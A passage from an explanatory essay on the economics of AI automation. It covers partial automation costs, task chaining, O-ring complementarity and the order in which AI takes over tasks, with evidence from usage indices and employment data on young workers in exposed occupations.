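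Suppose the fixed costs come to $20,000 a year. A firm with 10,000 returns pays $2 extra per return, and AI with checking is cheaper than the accountant if its success rate is above 34%. A firm with 1,000 returns pays $20 extra per return, which raises the threshold to 52%. A firm with 200 returns pays $100 extra per return, so even a perfect system would cost more than the accountant. AI should therefore reach the largest firms first. Fitting a new machine into an existing business can also take a long time. AT&T took most of a century after the invention of the mechanical telephone switch to finish automating its exchanges.

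### When partial automation costs least

The tax firm takes the AI system's success rate as given. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how accurate a system to build. Moderate accuracy is fairly cheap, but each further improvement costs more than the last, so the firm may do best to stop early and let people finish the work. The firm picks the accuracy that minimizes:

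cost = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × L + κ

Here L is the cost of having people do the whole task, δ is the share of the task that AI could in principle do, r is the fraction of that share that AI actually takes over, and κ is the cost of building and running the system. Higher accuracy raises both r and κ. If r is 1, AI does everything it could in principle do, which Li and colleagues call full automation.

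To calculate r, they measure how much uncertainty the AI system removes. A zoologist who has to identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species starts with an uncertainty, or entropy, of ln(500), about 6.2. Li and colleagues assume that the time a person needs is proportional to the uncertainty that person has to remove. Therefore:

r = (initial uncertainty − uncertainty after AI) / (initial uncertainty − uncertainty acceptable in finished work)

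Suppose the AI system narrows the choice to five or six equally likely species, which is an uncertainty of 1.7, and the finished work is allowed an uncertainty of 0.2. The system has then removed 4.5 of the 6.0 units of uncertainty that need to be removed, so r is 75%. The zoologist does the remaining quarter of the work by choosing from the shortlist.

Li and colleagues estimated the cost of accuracy by training image-recognition models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Their fitted curves imply that a small system would replace 80% of the labour in a task with two categories but only 35% in a task with 500. A system 20 times as large, with four times the data and five times the training steps, would replace 91% of the labour in the two-category task and 75% in the 500-category task.

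They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using wage data and a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations. If every firm has to build its own system, the savings from automation justify the cost for only 10.8% of the pay that goes to automatable visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run. Their figures support this mainly when each firm builds its own system. If one system could serve the whole economy, automation would be worthwhile for 99.6% of that pay, and 95.8% would be fully automated. Even when firms share a system only within their industry, the partly automated tasks are on average 93% automated. Millions of users share today's general-purpose models, which makes the economy-wide figures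 more relevant, though each firm still has its own last-mile costs of adapting a model to its work.

The number of categories a task involves also matters. If firms within an industry shared AI systems, AI could take over about 24% of airport security screeners' work time, nearly all through full automation, because screeners mostly sort images into a few categories. For zoologists, whose visual tasks involve about 250 categories, the share is about 6%, all through partial automation.

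This evidence covers only computer vision. Even with economy-wide sharing, the work AI could profitably take over accounts for less than 4% of all US pay. The link between uncertainty and working time comes largely from experiments on reaction times and reading, and may not apply to identifying a wild animal. The model also assumes that people can take over exactly where the AI system stops. In practice, they may have to check whether its shortlist is wrong. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate. Adding the cost of checking would make partial automation less attractive.

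### Handing over several steps at once

A firm can also save on checking by giving AI several consecutive steps and checking only the final result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call this a chain. In their model, AI completes a step with probability q = α^d, where α is the quality of the AI system, between 0 and 1, and d is how difficult the step is for AI. If the result is wrong, the worker has the AI system repeat the whole chain until it is right. The expected human time is:

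time for a chain = time to prompt and check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain is less likely to succeed, since the product rule applies, but it needs no more checks per attempt than a single step. In one of their examples, a job has three steps, with times given here in minutes:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to prompt and check AI | AI success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
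| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decided on each step separately, it would give the first two to a person and only the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Chaining all three with AI takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, so AI does the second step even though it usually fails at it. Giving that step to a person would break the chain, and someone would have to spend 25 minutes either doing the first step or checking it.

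The order of the steps can also determine whether a firm uses AI at all. In another example, two of four steps suit AI fairly well. If they alternate with the other two, the fastest plan is for a person to do all four, which takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

A small improvement in AI can make a firm reorganize its work. Demirer and colleagues describe a job that takes a person 14 minutes and has an easy step and a hard one. When α is below 0.5, the firm doesn't use AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the worker's time falls slowly to about 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, the firm has AI do both steps in a chain, and the worker's time falls almost ten times as fast, to 4 minutes when α reaches 1. The worker's total time doesn't jump at 0.92, but the worker switches abruptly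 from doing the hard step to checking the final result.

These calculations assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That is doubtful, because GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. A worker could repeat a chain containing such a task forever without success. The model also assumes that a final result is equally easy to check however many steps AI has done. Demirer and colleagues note that longer chains could take longer to check, and argue that chaining would still be worthwhile if the extra time were small enough.

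To test their theory, they combined O\*NET's task lists with data on which tasks people use the AI model Claude for. AI-executed tasks appeared in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, a task was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be AI-executed if the task just before or after it was too, a sizable difference given that only 13% of all tasks counted as AI-executed. Tasks two places away made no difference.

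O\*NET doesn't record the order in which workers do their tasks, so a language model supplied it. In a separate set of business processes whose order practitioners had documented, the average run was only 1.16 steps, though still longer than chance would produce. The results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Neighbouring tasks may go to AI together because they use the same documents or software, not because chaining saves checks. An average run of 1.45 tasks also means that most runs were a single task. Because the study didn't follow firms as AI improved, it can't show whether they reorganize suddenly at some level of quality.

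### When one weak task spoils the rest

Chaining links neighbouring steps through the cost of checking. Tasks can also depend on each other because poor work on one lowers the value of all the others. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. It traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the theory to AI. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

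output = quality₁ × quality₂ × … × qualityₙ

Suppose an item takes three tasks to make and sells for $1,000 multiplied by the quality of each task. A worker does each task at a quality of 0.8, so the item sells for $512. Machines can do only two of the tasks, each at a quality of 1. One machine raises the price to $640, a gain of $128, and the second raises it to $800, a further gain of $160. If each machine costs $140, buying one loses money, but buying both gains $288 for $280. If the machines' quality were 0.99, buying both would gain only about $272, so the firm would buy neither. An improvement in quality from 0.99 to 1 can therefore take the firm from no machines to two.

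Gans and Goldfarb also link tasks through the worker's time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much the firm gains from automating the next, and the firm may have to automate several tasks at once.

The worker's remaining task also becomes more valuable. In the example, raising the quality of the third task from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $64 when the worker does all three tasks, and $100 when perfect machines do the other two. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's pay. Gans and Goldfarb argue that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other in this way. These theoretical results depend on the qualities multiplying, which they don't in many jobs. For example, a hotel clerk who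 answers emails badly can still check in guests well.

### People in the gaps

People can make an unreliable system useful by doing what it can't, so employers benefit from AI long before it can do a whole job. But the human part of the work limits how much total output can rise. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

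A bottleneck could produce these figures. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% even if nothing else changed. Infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Even a sudden leap in AI's coding ability would then have a modest effect on output. But it may also be that some of the extra coding was of little value, or that programmers put more into each release.

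This smoothing lasts only while people still have work to do. If AI sped up the other work 2.8-fold as well, releases would rise by 180% rather than 30%. In the O-ring example, the third task is worth more to the worker only until a cheap machine can do it too. The firm then no longer needs the worker, whose pay may have been at its highest just before.

Rising demand can protect jobs during partial automation, but not after it. When the AI system in the tax example succeeds 90% of the time, the accountant's work per return falls from $100 to $40. Accountants would have as much work as before if lower prices brought in two and a half times as many returns. Once the firm stops checking the AI's returns, additional returns create no more of this work for accountants.

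Online freelance markets record each worker's jobs and earnings, so researchers can use them to look for this turning point. In *AI and Jobs* (2023), Qiao, Rui and Xiong proposed that every occupation has an "inflection point", before which workers gain when AI improves and after which they lose. They argued that AI had already passed this point in translation but not in web development, and then examined data from a large freelance platform. After the release of ChatGPT, translators got fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers did better.

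The results match the prediction, but two occupations and one event can't establish that a turning point exists. ChatGPT may have been a substitute for translators and a help to web developers regardless of how good it was. It may also have created new demand for websites that use AI. A stronger test would be to follow a single occupation as AI improves and see whether its workers first gain and then lose.

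## Which tasks does each pattern predict AI will take over?

A firm can hand a task to AI only once AI does it well enough. Which tasks reach that point first, and how suddenly, depends on two factors. One is how sharply AI's success rate at a task changes as AI improves. The other is whether AI masters tasks from easiest to hardest for people or in an order specific to machines. Together, these factors give four cases, with different predictions for the same worker.

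Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, part of a series on how people use its Claude models, estimates how many years of schooling each O\*NET task requires. For travel agents, the estimates are 11.5 years for collecting payment, 12.0 for printing or requesting tickets, 13.4 for computing the cost of a trip, and 13.5 for planning and selling tour packages. Suppose each year of schooling is one unit of difficulty, and AI gains one unit of ability a year.

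**Sharp change, human order.** With a slope of 10, success on each task rises from 5% to 95% in about seven months. AI learns to collect payment first and to handle tickets half a year later. After about ten months of little change, it learns to compute costs and plan tours at almost the same time, because people find these about equally hard. A travel agent who moves from handling tickets to planning tours gains 18 months before AI can do the task.

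**Gradual change, human order.** With a slope of 1, each task takes almost six years to go from 5% to 95%, so the changes overlap. When AI collects payment correctly half the time, it already plans a good tour 12% of the time. A travel agent who moves to planning tours competes with AI that is worse at that task but keeps improving.

**Sharp change, machine order.** A language model can compute costs and plan tours from text alone, but handling tickets and payments requires access to airline and bank systems. Suppose the difficulties for AI are 11.5 for costs, 12.0 for tours, 13.4 for tickets and 13.5 for payment. AI then takes over costs and tours in little more than a year, and later takes over tickets and payment together. A travel agent who had moved from payments to tours to protect their job would lose their work sooner than if they had stayed.

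If change is gradual and follows machine order, AI gets better at planning tours over about six years. The agent has plenty of time but has to watch AI's tour planning directly, because AI's failures with payments don't show how well it plans tours.

| Case | Tasks AI masters first | Tasks that go together | Warning for workers | Does harder work protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, human order | Those people find easiest | Those equally hard for people | Short on each task, longer for people doing harder ones | Yes, until AI reaches that level |
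| Gradual, human order | Those people find easiest | All improve, with easy ones ahead | Years | Partly |
| Sharp, machine order | Those with no demand AI can't meet | Those sharing a demand AI has just learned to meet | Short, and easier tasks are no guide | Only if it needs something AI lacks |
| Gradual, machine order | Those with no demand AI can't meet | All improve, from uneven starting points | Years, but only tests of AI on that task reveal it | Only if it needs something AI lacks |

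### Moravec's flood

Moravec (1998), in *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, likened growing computer power to a flood that covers one human ability after another. The physicist Max Tegmark later drew this as a "landscape of human competence". In his caption, reproduced in LifeArchitect's *AI: The Great Flood*, elevation represents difficulty for computers, and sea level represents what they can do. Despite its name, the landscape ranks tasks by how hard they are for computers, not for people. Moravec had also observed in 1988 that tasks people find hard are often easy for AI, and the reverse, so long division would be near the shore and folding laundry on a mountain.

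The flood metaphor is closer to the "crashing waves" of Mertens and colleagues than to their "rising tides". In the flood metaphor, a task is unaffected until AI becomes capable enough to do it, whereas a rising tide improves AI's results on every task at once. Slow progress gives people whose work is hard for computers a long warning, but only if they know how hard it is for computers.

### Problems that need two kinds of knowledge

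Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, combine a sharp threshold with a machine-specific order in an economic model. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1 in each of two kinds of knowledge, x₁ and x₂. A machine with knowledge m₁ and m₂ solves it only if:

m₁ ≥ x₁ and m₂ ≥ x₂

A machine that falls slightly short in either area produces nothing. AI has more knowledge than people in one area and less in the other.

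Suppose a travel problem requires both knowledge of fares and visa rules and an understanding of clients. A machine scores 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second, while a travel agent scores 0.5 and 0.8. If every combination of difficulties is equally common, the machine solves 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of problems and the agent solves 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Although each problem has sharp thresholds, the machine's share again rises smoothly as it learns.

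The agent's gain from better AI depends on how the two can work together. Together they solve 52% of problems if each can offer only a complete solution, but 72% (0.9 × 0.8) if the AI can supply the visa rules while the agent judges what the client will put up with.

When machines do the routine work and pass on the problems they can't solve, the agent can solve 62% of those problems if partial solutions can be combined. If the machine's understanding of clients improves from 0.3 to 0.5, that share falls to 49%, and the value of the agent's time falls too. If its knowledge of fares and visas improves from 0.9 to 1 instead, the share rises to 71%, because the machine stops passing on problems the agent couldn't have solved either.

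Ide and Talamàs show that, in their model, progress where AI is already stronger than people always raises workers' income. Progress where AI is weaker than people lowers their income if partial solutions can be combined, and can raise or lower it if they can't. Harder work therefore protects workers only if the difficulty lies where AI is weaker. The model treats all people as identical, so it can't show which workers would gain or lose.

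### When more intelligence stops helping

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, also expect AI to take over tasks in a machine-specific order, but their theory doesn't specify how sharply success on a single task changes. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery, classroom teaching and live courtroom advocacy count as physical because someone has to be there, however much thought the work takes. AI is getting cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so they expect firms to automate intelligence tasks first and workers to move toward physical ones. For example, a travel agent might become a city tour guide.

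In their main scenario the two sectors complement each other, so extra intelligence helps less and less if physical inputs stay the same. A simple equation of the kind they use is:

output = 2 / (1/physical + 1/intelligence)

If both inputs are 1, output is 1. If only intelligence increases, doubling it raises output to 1.33 and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.82, but no amount of intelligence can raise output above 2. This levelling-off concerns AI's value to the whole economy, and AI's success on individual tasks could still change sharply or gradually.

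Kording and Marinescu cite the Swedish earnings plateau as evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. The plateau is weak support given the Finnish and Norwegian results, but their argument rests mainly on how hard it is to replace physical goods and services with virtual ones. They also suggest checking whether the intelligence sector's share of employment falls, because in their model automation can lower wages only if it does.

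### What exposure indices can show

Economists often summarize these predictions in an exposure index, which scores occupations by how much of their work AI could do or affect. One index, by Felten and colleagues, adds up how closely various AI applications relate to the abilities an occupation needs. Another, by Eloundou and colleagues, uses GPT-4's ratings of O\*NET tasks. The resulting rankings can look odd by human standards. For example, *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations.

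Gao and Huang (2026) argue in *The atomic structure of work* that adding up many ratings makes exposure look smoother than it is. If AI scores 1, 1 and 0.3 on an activity's three requirements, the average is 0.77, but a bottleneck rule, which takes the lowest score, gives 0.3. When Gao and Huang built an index with this kind of rule, scores bunched at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

The scoring method can produce bunched scores that look like thresholds. If raters choose from a short list of values, the lowest of several ratings is always one of those values, while their average can fall between them. Both the bunching and the smoothness of the other indices are therefore weak evidence about whether AI's performance changes sharply.

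Gao and Huang's ranking of work activities is more useful. They had language models break 1,961 O\*NET work activities into 15,817 small steps, then grouped the steps by the wording of their descriptions. On their index, activities dominated by planning and design averaged 0.50, and those dominated by physical work with tools averaged 0.05. The other groups' averages were all within about 0.11 of each other. But in Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of which jobs computers could take over, the two extremes were reversed.

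How hard people find planning and plumbing can't have changed that much in a decade, so no fixed scale of human difficulty fits both rankings. A fixed scale of machine difficulty doesn't fit them either, because new methods can change which tasks are harder for machines as well as make machines more capable overall. However, these rankings record judgments about AI rather than its measured performance, and Gao and Huang acknowledge that the reversal partly reflects what counted as automation at the time.

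### Which tasks people give to AI

Usage records are more informative than ratings, but they reflect both what AI can do and what people have chosen to adopt. For its January index, Anthropic had Claude classify a million conversations from its consumer app and a million requests from software businesses had built on Claude, all from one week in November 2025. The O\*NET tasks in the consumer conversations required an estimated 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the US economy.

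Claude's users have it do the two travel agent tasks that need the most schooling, planning tours and computing costs, while people still handle tickets and payments. Technical writers' tasks show the same pattern. Claude covers analyzing developments in a field (18.7 years of schooling) and reviewing published material (16.4), but not drawing sketches (13.6) or observing production (13.5). Real estate managers' tasks are an exception. Claude covers sales records (12.8) and comparing rents with market rates (12.6), but not securing loans or negotiating with architects.

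These examples are evidence against the idea that AI takes over tasks strictly in order of how hard they are for humans, though years of schooling are a rough measure of difficulty. Anthropic estimated them with a model that compares a task's wording with the education typical of different occupations. By this measure, connecting wires to a circuit breaker needs little education, although most graduates couldn't do it safely. Collecting payments for travel agents may also be missing from the data because ordinary booking websites already do it, rather than because it is hard for AI.

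Which tasks AI does also depends on who adopts it first. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index reports that consumer use had diversified and the average conversation involved slightly lower-paid work than before. It also reports that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get a successful answer. People can therefore start or stop using AI for a task without any change in the models.

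The gap between capability and use is large. In a March 2026 study of the labor market, Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory do 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but actual use of Claude covered 33%. Some of the difference must be work people give to other companies' models, but most of it probably reflects slow adoption or an optimistic estimate of capability.

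Counting tasks can also misrepresent how much of a job AI can do. Anthropic's January index therefore weights Claude's success rate on each task by the time the task takes, to estimate how much of the working day Claude could complete successfully. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the day. It covers half of microbiologists' tasks but not their laboratory research, which takes the most time. For radiologists, it does well at interpreting images and writing reports but doesn't cover hands-on and administrative work. If AI took over tasks in order of how difficult they are for people, it would have taken over the administrative work first.

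### Success by schooling and time

The success rates fit the human order of difficulty slightly better than the usage data do. In consumer conversations, Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that need less than a high school education and 66% of college-level ones. That difference is only about 0.2 in log-odds, so knowing how much schooling a task takes barely helps predict whether Claude will succeed.

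People have a reason to use AI for difficult work even if it fails a little more often. Anthropic estimates that Claude makes high-school-level tasks nine times as fast and college-level tasks twelve times as fast. An hour of work would then take about seven minutes at the high-school level and five at the college level, so the time saved is nearly the same. But a graduate's time usually costs more, so saving it is worth more.

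Task length matters more than schooling. In the business data, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If tasks in these two groups typically take half an hour and five hours, the slope is about −0.6 per tenfold increase in length, which is between the MIT study's slope and the one Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data. Success fell much more slowly in consumer conversations, perhaps because people could break up a long task and correct Claude along the way. A straight line through the results reaches 50% success at 3.5 hours for businesses and would reach it at about 19 hours for consumers.

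These slopes could be too flat. People choose which tasks to bring, so they may leave out long ones they expect to fail. Claude also estimated both the success rates and the times, and errors in either would blur the relationship. The figures are averages, so they fit both gradual change and sharp thresholds.

Workers' expectations also fit both patterns. For Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, about 9,700 Claude users reported what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own now, and what share they expected it to do in a year. People in more exposed occupations gave higher figures for the present, but expected about the same increase as everyone else. Anthropic calls this consistent with a "rising tide". It would also be consistent with crashing waves if AI suddenly became able to do a few tasks in every occupation each year.

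People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI can do now about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. The more experienced group may do harder work, which would fit the human order, or work that depends on unwritten knowledge of colleagues and clients, which would fit a machine order. They may also overestimate how much their work depends on them.

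### Which workers are losing jobs

Employment data are closer to what workers care about, but they measure AI's abilities less directly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, while employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, as ranked by GPT-4's task ratings, grew by about 4%.

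The change was much larger among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three, so employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

The gap has widened steadily, by 15 percentage points in the 32 months after ChatGPT's release, reaching 15% in July 2025, and by 4 points in the next 11 months. If AI had taken over many tasks at once, the gap should have jumped. But steady growth doesn't require AI to improve gradually, because firms could reach their own thresholds for adopting it at different times.

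Job losses follow a different order across occupations than within them. Across occupations, the losses fall more on work that people find harder, since highly exposed jobs tend to employ more graduates. Within those occupations, beginners lose out, and they presumably do the easier work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, more readily than tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. A single order for AI, from codified to tacit knowledge, would explain both patterns. But a firm that needs fewer people for any reason can also cut its workforce by hiring less, which hurts beginners most.

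The strongest sign that AI plays a part comes from data on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payroll records with Anthropic's data on whether users hand a task to Claude or work on it with Claude. When the share of handed-over work was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. Collaborative use was not associated with lower growth, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2 points higher.

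Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, but only 9 points lower after they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. The adjustment removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces what people learn in college, but the smaller figure is more accurate if graduates' job prospects worsened for other reasons. Exposed occupations had also grown unusually fast early in the pandemic and were falling back before ChatGPT appeared, though they had returned to about their earlier position by November 2022.

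Other studies find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or young people without degrees in summer 2026. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' chatbot use to official records and found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). They concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among young Danes. Unemployment and earnings can stay flat while hiring shifts between occupations, so these results don't directly contradict the payroll data, but they make large overall losses unlikely.

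If the most exposed occupations can represent the intelligence sector, Kording and Marinescu's condition for falling wages is only just met, because those occupations' share of employment in the payroll sample fell by about 2% (not two percentage points). Base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs.

Companies that use AI heavily describe similar changes. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions made up a shrinking share of the company's hiring. By August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their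 week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Technical expertise takes years to acquire, so at this unusual company, at least, difficult work seems to offer less protection than work that people still have to direct.
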